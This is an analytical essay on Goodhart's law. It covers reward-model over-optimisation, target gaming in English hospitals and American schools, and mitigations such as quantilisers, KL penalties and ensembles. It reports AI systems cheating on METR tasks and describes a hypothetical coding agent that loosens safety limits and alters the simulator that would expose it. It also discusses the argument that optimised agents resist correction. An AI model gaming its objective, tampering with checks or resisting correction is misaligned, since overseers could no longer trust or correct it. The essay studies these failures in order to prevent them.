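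The scoring of cheating raises a similar problem. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a system can complete half the time. In June 2026, its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours if runs in which the system cheated counted as failures, and more than 270 hours if they counted as successes. A scoring choice that changes the estimate by a factor of more than 20 could easily hide a levelling off or a decline in what the system can do without cheating. Anyone running an experiment that increases optimisation pressure would face the same choice, though METR's figures don't come from such an experiment.

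### Must strong optimisation eventually do harm?

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a limit on optimisation, because they can't know where it will start to do harm. Their argument has four main parts:

1. A trained system never fully satisfies the objective its developers wrote down. Its design is limited, its data are incomplete, and training doesn't find the best possible solution.
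2. The objective doesn't fully capture what the developers want.
3. The resulting error probably has a thicker tail than the goal, because it can grow in any direction that the objective leaves unconstrained.
4. Systems that act on their own will tend to resist correction, because staying in operation helps them to score well.

Maier and colleagues conclude that strong optimisation will eventually lead to an irreversible loss of control.

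The first two parts are easy to accept, but they show only that errors exist. The third is doubtful. Maier and colleagues say that nobody can know the tail of the error, since nobody can write down the goal, and this makes it hard to justify calling an unfavourable tail the likely default. They acknowledge that the theorems they cite cover only particular distributions. They also cite Majka and El-Mhamdi's second model, in which the goal falls faster when the tail is lighter. That result fits poorly with their claim that relative thickness matters most.

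Even if the third part is true, it isn't enough to support the conclusion Maier and colleagues draw. When errors are independent and heavy-tailed, pressing harder returns the goal to its starting average, whereas they predict behaviour increasingly opposed to what developers intended. That would require the highest-scoring systems to be disproportionately harmful, which they expect because of the fourth part. Their case therefore depends more on whether highly optimised systems resist correction than on the mathematics of tails.

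The case for a fixed limit is stronger when it rests on the difficulty of locating the breaking point in advance. Gao and colleagues predicted the later part of a curve from the earlier part, but they had a gold model that could easily score every answer. Developers could try the same with careful human judgements of the highest-scoring outputs, repeated as the pressure increases. A fixed limit would be harder to justify if predictions made at low pressure kept succeeding at high pressure, and easier to justify if errors became larger and more harmful among the top outputs. But this test requires going past the peak, which is acceptable for chatbot answers but unacceptable for a system that people might be unable to switch off.

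### How much a safe objective has to contain

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) reach a similar conclusion without relying on tails. They consider an agent that knows its environment perfectly and pursues a fixed objective that scores only outcomes. They ask how much information about human preferences the objective must contain to avoid catastrophe.

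Marklund and colleagues compare a robot that moves at random with a superintelligent robot that pursues a random objective. The first will probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but safe. The second might rearrange the world into something people would hate. They count a result as catastrophic if its value falls below a chosen threshold between these two outcomes. In their main example, a coding agent for an electricity company has an objective that penalises power cuts. Many cuts are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits to reduce them. It then alters the simulator that would have revealed the danger.

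Their theorem says that a safe objective must contain at least

(1 / p) × D

bits of information about what people want. Here p is the highest average probability with which a capable agent could bring about any particular outcome, and D measures how far the safety threshold lies above what a random objective would achieve. If even the most attainable outcome is possible only rarely, the objective has to identify many safe alternatives, and 1/p is roughly how many.

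Suppose the threshold is 0.5 on a scale where the best outcome is worth 1, and a random objective achieves about 0.01. D is then about 2.3 bits. If p is one in a billion, the objective needs at least 2.3 billion bits. That is only about 290 megabytes, but a comparison between two outcomes supplies at most one bit, so the 300,000 comparisons that Aouad and colleagues used supply at most 300,000 bits. The comparisons may not have to supply all the information, because reward models usually start from language models that have already learned a lot about human preferences from text. Marklund and colleagues think identifying even one safe outcome could take terabytes, far more than in this example.

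The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome doesn't help predict the value of another. In reality, people who dislike a blackout in one town will dislike one in the next. Marklund and colleagues therefore extend the theorem to groups of outcomes, where learning the value of one outcome reveals the value of its whole group but nothing about other groups. They argue that this hardly helps, because similar outcomes should be about equally attainable, so if one outcome in a group is unattainable, the others are too.

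That argument works for narrow groups, but it looks weak for broad ones. An agent can usually keep the lights on across an electricity grid, even though it can seldom bring about one exact sequence of events there. If people's preferences depend mainly on broad features like this, p could be close to 1, and the theorem would require only a few bits. If safety depends on a great many details that don't follow from one another, the requirement could be as large as Marklund and colleagues fear. They leave more realistic kinds of generalisation to future work.

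The result also depends on fixing the objective before the agent learns about the world, and Marklund and colleagues suggest that continuing to learn from people might weaken the result. They also prove what they call Goldilocks' law. However little information an objective may contain, some objective, optimised with some level of pressure, does better than an uninformed agent, provided that some of the best uninformed policies turn out better than others. The theorem supports the idea of a useful middle range, but it doesn't identify the right level of pressure or guarantee that the gain is worth having.

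Aouad and colleagues' results give the independence assumption some indirect support, since a model that treats answers as independent draws fitted real reward models well. But those were ordinary chatbot answers, and a formula can fit the average gain without predicting rare disasters correctly. A better test would train reward models on some kinds of outcome and check them on quite different kinds found by a stronger search. If the number of comparisons needed to avoid bad choices kept growing in step with the number of possible outcomes, Marklund and colleagues' assumption would look sound. If it soon stopped growing, people's preferences would be much easier to learn than the theorem assumes.

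## Whether targets have harmed institutions more than they helped

Gao and colleagues could tell that their language model was getting worse because they scored its answers with a second model that was not used to train it. Managers of hospitals and schools seldom have a second score like this. Researchers have found something close to one for two sets of targets, those for waiting times in English hospitals and those for test scores in American schools. The results are more favourable to targets than the worst stories about them.

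### Checking a gain with a second measure

When a school's test scores rise, its pupils may have learned more, or the school may have drilled them in the kinds of question the test uses, kept weak pupils from taking it, or changed pupils' answers. Researchers try to distinguish these explanations by finding a second measure of the same goal that nobody is rewarded for improving. Real learning should raise both measures, while drilling and cheating should mostly raise the first.

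Suppose scores on the rewarded test rise by 0.6 standard deviations and scores on the second test rise by 0.2. If the two tests cover the same material equally well, about two-thirds of the reported gain is inflation, but the pupils know more than they did. A wide gap between the tests shows that the reported gain was exaggerated, but not that the target did harm. To judge harm, we need a comparison group to tell whether scores on the second test rose by more or less than they would have without the target.

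The check may miss real learning if the second test covers other skills, and it can't detect damage to anything that both tests leave out.

### Waiting lists in England and Scotland

Long waits for routine operations had troubled the National Health Service (NHS) for decades. In 2000 the government told English hospitals that by the following March nobody should wait more than 18 months for admission, and it tightened the limit in steps to six months by the end of 2005. The limit reached 18 weeks in 2008, according to OHE, a health-economics research group. The government published each hospital's results as part of a regime that people called "targets and terror". Managers who missed the targets could lose their jobs, and those who met them got more freedom.

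In *Incentives and Targets in Hospital Care*, Propper, Sutton and colleagues (2008) used Scotland as a comparison group because it shared England's health policy until 1999 but afterwards neither published hospitals' waiting times nor punished managers over them. They measured how outcomes in England changed between the late 1990s and 2000 to 2004, then subtracted the change in Scotland.

| Outcome | Change in England compared with Scotland |
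|---|---|
| Average wait | 13 days shorter |
| Wait that one patient in ten exceeded | 55 days shorter |
| Median wait | no clear change |
| Non-emergency admissions | 11% higher |
| Emergency admissions and length of stay | no clear change |
| Deaths within 30 days, all admissions | 0.33 percentage points lower |
| Deaths within 30 days, heart attacks | 2.1 percentage points lower |

The difference in waits arose mostly because they got longer in Scotland. Apart from a slight trend that both countries shared, the estimates imply that the average wait rose by 12 days in Scotland and barely changed in England. The wait that one patient in ten exceeded rose by 48 days in Scotland and fell by 7 in England. Most of the benefit credited to the targets is therefore the prevention of a rise that England might otherwise have had. The size of the effect depends on the assumption that waits in England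 would have risen as they did in Scotland. This is plausible because, as Propper and colleagues point out, waits followed a similar course in Wales and Northern Ireland.

The evidence on very long waits is clearer. Bevan and Hood (2006), in *What's measured is what matters*, report that by March 2003 almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than 12 months, compared with 10% of those on the list in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland. In *Did 'Targets and Terror' Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?* (2008), Propper and colleagues found that the comparison with Scotland depended on whether they used published or unpublished data, but that in both cases the regime reduced the share of patients waiting a long time.

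The deaths in the table are the closest we have to a second measure. Hospitals' ratings depended partly on death rates, but much more on waiting times. If managers had shortened the list by neglecting sicker patients, more of those patients would probably have died. Fewer did, although the targets may not be the reason. Propper and colleagues also compared English hospitals by how many of their patients were about to exceed the waiting limit. Hospitals with more such patients were under more pressure, but had neither more nor fewer deaths. If the targets had been saving lives, we would expect those hospitals to improve most. So the study gives fairly good evidence that the targets didn't raise death rates among the patients hospitals treated, and weak evidence that they lowered them.

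### The patients who left the list

A hospital could also shorten its list without treating anyone. It could suspend patients who were not medically ready or could not attend, which stopped the count of their waiting time, or it could remove them from the list. When an extra 1% of a hospital's waiting patients were in danger of exceeding the limit, it typically admitted about 40 more patients that quarter, removed about 14 more from the list and suspended about 8 more.

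Some of this was surely legitimate, since patients on a waiting list may die or get treatment elsewhere. Propper and colleagues concluded that it was either better management or too limited to affect overall outcomes. But they acknowledged that their death rates covered only patients who received treatment. Suspended patients may have had to wait longer, and some of those removed may never have been treated at all. The hospitals reported only totals, so the researchers couldn't trace these patients, whom a manager gaming the target was most likely to harm.

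Bevan and Hood collected evidence of such harm. The National Audit Office found that nine NHS trusts, the bodies that run hospitals, had improperly adjusted their waiting lists, affecting nearly 6,000 patient records. In a third of ambulance trusts, inspectors found signs that someone had "corrected" response times to bring them under the eight-minute limit. Some emergency departments left patients queuing in ambulances outside until staff were confident they could deal with them within four hours of letting them in.

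In the worst case, a hospital met its target for new eye patients by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. At least 25 patients lost their sight over two years, a harm that death rates would not have shown. The case illustrates the scarcity argument, because new and returning patients needed the same appointments and only new patients counted towards the target.

It is hard to say how typical these cases were. The studies that Bevan and Hood cite found gaming at between 7% and 33% of the organisations examined, depending on the target. But nobody audited the figures systematically, and many cases came to light only by chance. Bevan and Hood concluded that the reported improvements were dramatic, but that nobody knew how far they were genuine or how far losses elsewhere offset them. They still wanted to keep targets, but with proper audits of the data, random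 inspections and less advance warning of exactly what inspectors would measure.

### The four-hour target in emergency departments

English hospitals also had to admit, transfer or discharge nearly all emergency patients within four hours of arrival. Bevan and Hood report that the official share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004.

Patient surveys provide a rough second measure. In 2002/03, 69% of patients said they had been in the department for less than four hours. Two years later 77% said so, when the official figure was 96%. Patients may have misremembered, or started counting earlier than the hospital did. But if their error was about the same in both surveys, the change between the surveys would still be about right. On that assumption, the improvement was real but considerably smaller than the official figures suggest. The surveys show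 a gain of 8 percentage points, compared with an official gain of about 18 over a slightly different period.

Kelman and Friedman (2009), in *Performance Improvement and Performance Dysfunction*, looked for side effects of England's emergency-room wait-time target in data from all 155 hospital trusts. They found that waits improved dramatically between 2003 and 2006, and found no evidence of any of the predicted harms. Because the target applied to every trust, they could not compare the results with English hospitals that had no target. A search like theirs can find only harms that somebody has thought of and recorded.

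Gruber, Hoe and Stoye (2023), in *Saving Lives by Tying Hands*, studied deaths and reached a more surprising conclusion. They could not compare emergency waits before and after the target because nobody had systematically recorded the earlier ones. According to an earlier draft (Gruber and colleagues, 2019), they instead examined 24.7 million visits between April 2011 and March 2013, when a very large number of patients left just before the four-hour mark. To estimate when patients would have left without the target, they fitted a smooth curve to departures well before and well after the limit. By this estimate, affected patients left 21 minutes sooner on average, and those whom the target moved from after the limit to before it left 59 minutes sooner.

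They couldn't compare death rates on either side of the limit, because patients who stay longer tend to be sicker. They first had to work out how many deaths to expect among the patients who now left before the limit. Suppose 80% of these patients would have left by then without the target, with a death rate of 1.5%, and the other 20% would have stayed longer, with a death rate of 3%. The expected death rate is then 1.8%. If the actual rate is 1.55%, the target has reduced deaths in this group by about 14%.

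Those rates are invented, but Gruber and colleagues did find a 14% reduction in deaths within 30 days among affected patients. After a year the reduction was 3%, partly because many more patients had died by then whether or not the target affected them.

The method assumes that the patients whom doctors hurried were typical of those who would otherwise have stayed past four hours. Gruber and colleagues tested this with characteristics that no target can change, such as age, and found no meaningful difference. They couldn't test characteristics missing from the records. If doctors hurried patients who looked healthier than their notes suggested, the estimate would overstate the number of lives saved. The estimate also applies to departments that had already reorganised around the target, so it doesn't show what happened when the target was introduced.

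Doctors met the limit partly by means that Bevan and Hood might call gaming. They admitted more patients to wards, apparently just to meet the time limit, and many of the extra patients received little treatment there. Government payments for inpatient care rose by about 5%. Yet fewer patients died. Gaming and a real benefit can occur together, so a list of the tricks hospitals used doesn't show whether patients were better or worse off overall.

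Shorter waits seem to explain the fall in deaths better than the extra admissions do, because deaths fell more among groups of patients whose waits had fallen more, but not among groups with more additional admissions. The researchers caution in VoxEU that this comparison isn't causal. A study of more than 5 million patients treated in England between 2016 and 2018, a later period, supports their interpretation. It found one extra death for every 82 patients whose admission was delayed until six to eight hours after they arrived, according to HealthExec's *Patients waiting 5-plus hours in the ED before hospital admission face increased mortality risk*. This is also a correlation, and the patients who waited longest may have differed in other ways.

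### Test scores in Kentucky and Chicago

American education has a better second measure than English hospitals do. The National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP) is a federal test taken by a sample of pupils in each state. It doesn't produce scores for individual pupils or schools, so a teacher has almost nothing to gain by preparing a class for it.

A 1998 RAND report by Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron compared Kentucky's results on its own state test with its results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP). Kentucky had introduced the state test in the early 1990s and offered schools cash rewards for raising their scores. Reading scores among nine- and ten-year-olds then rose by about three-quarters of a standard deviation in two years, a very large gain, but their NAEP reading scores did not rise at all. In mathematics, the gains on the state test were roughly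 four times as large as those on NAEP, and Kentucky's NAEP gains were about the same as the country's as a whole, which leaves very little improvement for the rewards to explain.

The state test may have measured skills that NAEP missed, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because Kentucky had based its test partly on NAEP's specifications. The study had no record of what happened in classrooms, so it couldn't show how much of the inflation came from coaching.

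Brian Jacob's 2005 study examined how Chicago schools responded to penalties for low test scores. From 1996, the city made pupils in certain grades repeat the year if they scored too low on a standard test, and put schools on probation if too few of their pupils reached the national norm. Scores rose sharply compared with both the city's earlier trend and other large Midwestern cities. Scores on a separate state test, which had no such consequences, did not rise comparably. Teachers placed more children in special education, held more children back pre-emptively and spent less effort on science and social studies, which didn't count towards the penalties.

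A few teachers cheated. In *Rotten Apples* (2003), Jacob and Steven Levitt searched Chicago's answer sheets for classes in which many pupils gave the same unlikely run of answers and whose scores jumped one year and fell back the next. They estimated that teachers or administrators cheated seriously in at least 4% to 5% of elementary classrooms each year, and found that cheating became more common when the incentives strengthened.

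In 2002, the city let Jacob and Levitt check their suspicions by retesting about 120 classes under close supervision. Scores in the suspected classes fell by more than a school year's worth of learning, while classes with large gains but no suspicious answers kept their gains. The retest separated good teachers from cheats who had looked equally successful on the first test. But most of Chicago's gain must have had a source other than cheating, because if 5% of classes inflate their scores by one year of learning, the city's average rises by only a twentieth of a year.

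### No Child Left Behind and later earnings

These results suggest that rewarding scores mainly raises the scores themselves. National evidence is more favourable to targets. The No Child Left Behind Act, which became law in 2002, required every state to test pupils regularly in reading and mathematics and to penalise schools that repeatedly fell short. In *The Impact of No Child Left Behind on Student Achievement* (2011), Thomas Dee and Brian Jacob judged the law entirely by NAEP scores.

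The No Child Left Behind Act covered every US state, so Dee and Jacob had no state without it to use as a comparison. But some states already held schools to account with similar penalties, so the law changed much less for them. Dee and Jacob compared trends in those states with trends in states where such penalties were new. By 2007, the law had raised mathematics scores among nine- and ten-year-olds by about 0.23 standard deviations. They found some improvement in mathematics among older pupils, especially low achievers, but none in reading among the younger ones.

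Dee and Jacob's result doesn't contradict the evidence from Kentucky, because they didn't measure how much scores had risen on the states' own tests, and those scores may have been badly inflated too. Their result shows that pupils can learn more mathematics under such a regime, even if those scores are inflated. It doesn't show what the schools gave up to achieve this, since neither set of tests covers curiosity or most of the other things parents want from a school.

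Adult outcomes cover more of the goal, and no school receives a bonus for what its pupils earn years later. In *School Accountability, Postsecondary Attainment, and Earnings* (2016), David Deming and colleagues followed pupils from Texas high schools of the 1990s. When a school was at risk of the lowest official rating, its pupils did better on the state test, were more likely to complete a four-year degree, and earned more at 25. When a school was trying to reach one of the higher ratings, its pupils gained nothing overall, and low-scoring pupils ended up with less education and lower earnings, apparently because schools moved some of them into special education, where their scores didn't count.

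The Texas study is probably the best evidence from either field, because its second measure is far removed from the test and much closer to what people want from schools. It found that the same rating system could help pupils at one threshold and harm pupils at another.

### Muller's case and the defenders' answer

The historian Jerry Muller gives the best-known general case against targets in *The Tyranny of Metrics* (2018). He criticises what he calls metric fixation, the belief that numbers can replace experienced judgement and that organisations improve when managers publish the numbers and attach rewards to them. He argues that rewarding people for their numbers draws effort away from everything else, discourages cooperation and risk-taking, and uses up the time of those who must collect and defend the figures. He isn't opposed to measurement, but thinks it works better when professionals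 use it to examine their own work, with little money or status at stake.

The studies above would miss much of the damage on Muller's list. None of them measured the hours nurses spent on paperwork or counted the good teachers who left because they disliked drilling. A finding of no measured harm is therefore weak evidence against the complaint that institutions neglect what they don't measure. The eye patients' cases, for example, came to light through a hospital's incident forms rather than its performance figures.

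Defenders of targets reply that critics compare real targets with an imaginary system in which professionals use their freedom well. The journalist Jeremy Laurance argues in *This time, the doctors didn't know best* that before targets, doctors used their clinical freedom to repeatedly put routine patients behind more urgent and more interesting ones, leaving some waiting up to two years. Bevan and Hood's own examples include the children's heart surgery unit in Bristol, where death rates were very high in the 1990s even though an official inquiry found that the staff were neither bad nor uncaring. But the star ratings that came later would not have exposed the problem, because they gave such deaths little or no weight.

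Laurance also writes that in 2006 Scotland had 50% more nurses than north-east England, while north-east England treated 50% more hospital inpatients. This comparison is a poor test of targets because the two places differed in many other ways. The stronger evidence for targets is that long waits persisted for 40 years under professional discretion and fell once managers' jobs depended on them. The writer Nicholas Timmins, whom LSE quotes in an account of Bevan's research, had no doubt that the approach reduced waiting times in England. Neither he nor Laurance shows that it improved hospital care as a whole.

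The evidence so far favours the defenders of targets on English waiting times, and Muller on much of what American schools reported as progress. Neither result settles the question for targets in general, partly because researchers study famous targets much more often than the thousands of minor ones that managers set.

### What the more successful targets had in common

Patients who want an operation also want it soon, so the waiting time is part of the goal, though only one part. A test score is only a proxy for what education is meant to achieve. Manheim points out that the goals of education include satisfaction with life, readiness for work, curiosity and good citizenship, which take years to appear and often conflict. Schools have many more ways to raise a score without serving those goals than a hospital has to get someone out of an emergency department.

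A bad starting point also seems to help. English waits were so long, and the Texas schools that feared the lowest rating were so weak, that crude pressure in the right direction could do little damage. Neth made the same argument about a philosophy department that hardly publishes anything. A school competing for a high rating already does most things fairly well, so it has more to lose and may find it easier to remove weak pupils from the figures than to teach everyone better.

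The English targets also tightened on a timetable that managers knew in advance. Propper and colleagues suggest that this encouraged hospitals to reorganise instead of finding a quick fix. Hospitals had little reason to let everyone wait until just under the limit, because the limit would soon fall, and the researchers found no clustering of waits there. The four-hour limit did not change, and waits clustered just under it for years.

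Extra money arrived at the same time as the targets. Propper and colleagues' results held after adjusting for spending, but they thought that reorganising a hospital was probably easier when resources were generous. Later experience fits this. According to the Nuffield Trust's *Improving access to treatment* (2024), the English NHS was missing nine of its eleven official waiting-time targets, and the Trust called for a limited number of targets based on how much care the service can actually provide. Managers who cannot meet a target honestly must either miss it or game it. Nick Davies, in *Targets alone will not solve the NHS backlog*, likewise argues that targets can work, but that poorly designed ones could do more harm than good.

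These explanations come from a few cases that differed in several ways at once. Mathematics improved under No Child Left Behind but reading didn't, for example, and none of the explanations accounts for that very well. One guess is that children learn mathematics mostly at school and reading partly at home, so a change in teaching affects mathematics more.

### A study that could settle more of it

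A fairer test would randomly assign hospitals or school districts to three groups. Managers in the first group would see their own figures privately. The government would publish the second group's figures. It would also publish the third group's figures, and attach rewards and penalties to them. Muller would expect the first group to do at least as well as the third on measures that carry no reward. Defenders of targets would expect the third group to do best, particularly where performance had been poor for years.

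The researchers would have to choose those unrewarded measures beforehand and keep some secret from the managers. In hospitals, they would need to follow everyone who joined a waiting list, including people the hospital later suspended or removed from it, as well as patients no target covered, such as those due for follow-up appointments. In schools, they would need a separate test for a random sample of pupils and, eventually, records of their education and earnings. They should also count staff hours and resignations, which Muller suspects are among the largest harms.

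Districts in the third group should face penalties of different strengths. Otherwise the study would show whether one particular target did good on balance, but not whether a milder version would have done more. The Texas results suggest that it might also matter which schools are under pressure, so the trial would need enough weak and strong schools to analyse them separately. A government would have to wait perhaps fifteen years for the earnings data, and few ministers would still be in office by then.

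## Whether to optimise less or to improve the model

A government that can't wait fifteen years for such a trial still has to choose between putting less pressure on its managers and giving them better targets. An engineer with a flawed reward model has the same choice. Optimising less leaves the proxy's errors in place and is meant to keep the search from reaching them. Improving the model removes some of the errors so that the search can safely go further.

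### Choosing at random from a trusted set

In a 2016 paper, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed optimising less by using a *quantiliser*. It starts with a trusted set of options, such as the things a person might ordinarily do, weighted by how likely each is. It ranks these options by the proxy and picks one at random from a top fraction, such as the top 10% or 1%. Her main result, as summarised in MIRI's *New paper* (2015), is that the expected harm from choosing from the top 10% is at most 10 times that from choosing from the whole trusted set, and at most 100 times for the top 1%.

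Suppose one option in 1,000 in the trusted set is disastrous. In the worst case, the proxy overrates the disastrous options so much that they all land in the top 1%. They then make up a tenth of that group, so a random choice from it has a 10% risk of being disastrous. A maximiser might pick a disastrous option every time. The table also gives the average proxy score of the chosen option, assuming scores follow a standard normal distribution.

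| Options chosen from | Highest possible risk of disaster | Average proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Whole trusted set | 0.1% | 0 |
| Top 10% | 1% | 1.75 |
| Top 1% | 10% | 2.67 |
| Top 0.1% | 100% | 3.37 |

Narrowing the choice from the top 10% to the top 1% raises the score by about half but multiplies the possible risk by ten. At 0.1% the guarantee is worthless. Still, as the forum post *when to use quantilization* explains, quantilising gets the highest proxy score of any method that limits how many times more likely any action may become than it was in the trusted set.

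The bound holds even if nobody knows which options are disastrous. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to picking an apple at random from a large heap that contains one rotten apple, where the pick is very likely safe. But it also raises the question of where trusted sets come from. People's past behaviour is a natural source for everyday tasks, but it helps little with tasks nobody has managed before. Marklund and colleagues point out that the great promise of superintelligent systems is that they could do things people don't know how to do, and a quantiliser based on human behaviour would rarely try them.

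A common objection to agents that settle for good enough is that they might build a maximiser to do their work. MIRI replies that a quantiliser will avoid this if building a maximiser is rare in the trusted set. MIRI also reports that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. Even a small risk adds up over many choices. If each of 100 independent choices carries a 1% risk, the chance of at least one disaster is 63%, compared with about 10% for someone who chooses from the whole trusted set each time.

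*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses a quantiliser that needs no human examples. The agent explores until it has visited every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is at or above a threshold, and stays there. This works well if few states have wrong observed rewards. For example, if 98 correctly scored states and two wrongly scored ones meet a threshold of 0.9, the agent has a 2% chance of picking a wrongly scored state. But if only the two wrongly scored states have an observed reward of 1, raising the threshold to 1 guarantees that the agent picks one of them.

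### Quantilisers in three games

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) tested quantilisers on three simulated tasks with flawed proxies. In one, a car had to climb out of a valley to a finishing line, but the proxy rewarded it for being far to the right, so a maximiser parked on the right-hand hill. In another, the proxy rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward, and the maximiser leaned until it fell over. In the third, a pinball game, a maximiser could score indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want.

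Human players provided between 380 and 3,835 examples for each game. The quantilisers learned to imitate only the examples with the highest proxy scores. They beat the maximisers in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation of all the examples only with the hopping robot, and only when they imitated the top 1%. In the other two tasks they did somewhat worse than plain imitation. The experiment therefore provides good evidence against maximising these proxies, but much weaker evidence that the proxies were worth using at all. It also provides little evidence about current AI systems, because it used small networks and simple games.

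Carey also works out when Taylor's guarantee applies. The examples must be acceptable on average in whatever the proxy leaves out, and the omitted part must have an upper limit on how good it can be. Otherwise a few examples that are brilliant in unmeasured ways could hide many harmful ones in the average. If the omitted part has a lower limit but no upper limit, either imitation or full optimisation gives a better guarantee than quantilising. If it has neither, only imitation gives any guarantee. Of the three games, only pinball met the conditions, yet quantilising didn't beat imitation there. Carey suggests that such failures can happen because a real quantiliser has only a sample of the trusted behaviour and imitates it imperfectly.

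### Stopping before the goal can fall

Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, turned their geometric explanation of reversal into a rule for stopping early. Once a policy has to slide along the boundary of what is possible, each further unit of distance adds less to the proxy. The designer supplies θ, the largest angle she thinks there could be between the direction that raises the proxy fastest and the one that raises the goal fastest. Training stops when

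proxy gain per unit of distance < sin θ × the largest possible gain per unit of distance.

If training continued, at least one goal within that angle of the proxy would start to fall.

We can plot the cleaning robot's plan as a point, with dusted rooms on one axis and vacuumed rooms on the other. The robot's proxy ignores dusting, which its owner values as much as vacuuming, so the proxy's direction and the owner's are 45 degrees apart. Until the plan uses the whole battery, each unit of distance the point moves adds one vacuumed room. After that, each unit adds less than one, because the robot also has to give up dusting.

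| Battery needed to vacuum a room | Proxy gain per unit of distance after the battery runs out | Final value if θ = 20° | Final value if θ = 45° | Final value if θ = 70° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 units | 0.45 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Half a unit | 0.89 | 12 | 12 | 10 |

With the correct angle, the rule stops the first robot at its peak and lets the second continue. An owner who trusts the proxy too much and sets θ at 20 degrees lets the first robot go past its peak, while one who trusts it too little stops the second robot too soon.

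When Karwowski and colleagues added the rule to their simulations, it prevented every reversal but reduced the reward by between 10% and 44% on average, depending on the size and type of environment. About four in five experiments had no reversal to prevent, so much of that loss brought no benefit. Karwowski and colleagues therefore recommend the rule mainly where avoiding a reversal is essential. Improving the model can reduce the loss, which tends to be smaller when the proxy is closer to the goal.

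The designer still has to know the angle. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating it from the amount of training data, or from expert judgements of the true reward if these are available but expensive. If the estimate is too low, the rule may do no better than ordinary training.

### Penalties for leaving a baseline

Another method, common among developers of language models, is to subtract a penalty that grows as the model moves away from its original behaviour, usually in proportion to the KL divergence. This works reasonably well when errors are light-tailed. With normally distributed scores, for example, a divergence of 0.22 can raise the average score by at most about 0.66 standard deviations.

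Heavy-tailed errors can make this penalty ineffective. Suppose the errors have nothing to do with the goal, and the chance of an error larger than x is 1/x³. A model could behave normally 99% of the time and otherwise give only answers with errors above 10,000. Its average proxy score would rise by about 150, at a divergence of 0.22. If it instead gave answers with errors above a million one time in a thousand, the score would rise by about 1,500 and the divergence would fall to about 0.03. In both cases, the answers would be no better than before. However large the penalty per unit of divergence, some strategy of this kind raises the score by more than the penalty. Kwa and colleagues prove this more generally.

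KL divergence can stay small despite the problem because it averages the logarithm of how much more likely each answer has become. In the first case, the extreme answers become ten billion times as likely, but the natural logarithm of ten billion is only 23, and the model gives such answers only 1% of the time. A quantiliser that chooses from the top 1% can't make any answer more than 100 times as likely. Real training may not find answers that were originally one in a trillion, and Kwa and colleagues' own tests of reward models found mostly light tails.

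In *Correlated Proxies* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan use a stricter measure, the chi-squared divergence, which averages squared changes in likelihood and so reacts strongly to rare answers that become common. They start from a proxy that correlates with the goal under the baseline's behaviour. If r is that correlation, χ² is the divergence, and we measure both gains in standard deviations, then

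gain in the goal ≥ [gain in the proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r.

For a quantiliser, choosing from the top 10% gives a χ² of 9, and choosing from the top 1% gives 99. If r is 0.9, which is high by the standards of most social science, and proxy scores are normally distributed, choosing from the top 10% is guaranteed to improve the goal by at least 0.5 standard deviations on average. For the top 1%, the formula guarantees an improvement only if r is above about 0.96, so a correlation of 0.9 is enough to justify moderate selection but not extreme selection.

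This is also the clearest case in which the two approaches depend on each other, because raising the correlation r between the proxy and the goal makes it safe to optimise harder. Estimating r still requires comparing the proxy with the goal, but only for ordinary behaviour, which is usually easier to judge than extreme behaviour.

### Using several models

Engineers can also train several imperfect reward models separately, as an *ensemble*, and count an answer as good only if all of them rate it highly. Thomas Coste and colleagues reported in 2023 that ensembles help reduce over-optimisation in language models.

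An ensemble works better the fewer mistakes its members share. Suppose each model wildly overrates one option in 100. We score each of 1,000 options by the lowest rating any model gives it, then choose the option with the highest score. With one model, we almost always choose an overrated option. With two models whose mistakes are independent, the chance that both overrate the same option is about 10%, and with three it is about 0.1%. But if half of each model's mistakes are common to all of them, we still choose an overrated option about 99% of the time, however many models we add. Reward models trained on the same human judgements may well share mistakes, for example if the judges all prefer long answers.

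*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) studies a related method called pessimistic selection. A language model writes N answers, and the selector lowers the scores it is uncertain about before choosing. This is similar to Bayesian shrinkage but deliberately errs on the low side. In the paper's theoretical model, the quality of answers is normally distributed, so even a perfect selector can't gain more than √(2 log N) standard deviations on average. The true best of 100 answers is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 10,000 about 3.9. Choosing from 100 answers instead of 10,000 therefore gives up only about a third of the possible gain, which is a fairly small loss when the proxy is doubtful.

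### Revising the proxy as it fails

A proxy that is wrong in the long run may still be good for a while, so another option is to replace it before it does harm. Neth discusses a procedure from Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. At each stage, the proxy covers the feature that adds the most value per unit of resources and the one that adds the least. The optimiser moves resources between these two and leaves the other features unchanged.

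Suppose a school spends 1 hour a week on science, 4 on art and 16 on arithmetic, and the value of each subject is the square root of its hours. The total value is 7. Adding an hour to science would raise the total most, and taking an hour from arithmetic would lower it least, so the school evens them out at 8.5 hours each, which raises the total to 7.83. An extra hour would now help most in art, so the school evens out art and science at 6.25 hours each, which raises the total to 7.92. The best possible total is 7.94, with 7 hours for each subject, and the school can get arbitrarily close to it by repeating the procedure.

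Neth objects that the school would have to know what an extra hour of every subject is worth. A school that knew this would hardly need a proxy. The school would also have to keep art constant while adjusting the other subjects, which is hard if it can't measure art.

Marklund and colleagues suggest a less demanding form of revision, in which an AI system keeps learning what people want as it works. People could respond to its behaviour, and it could ask about outcomes it was unsure of. The researchers leave open whether this would prevent catastrophe. People can usually correct a flaw once they have found it, but there may be too many possible flaws to find in advance.

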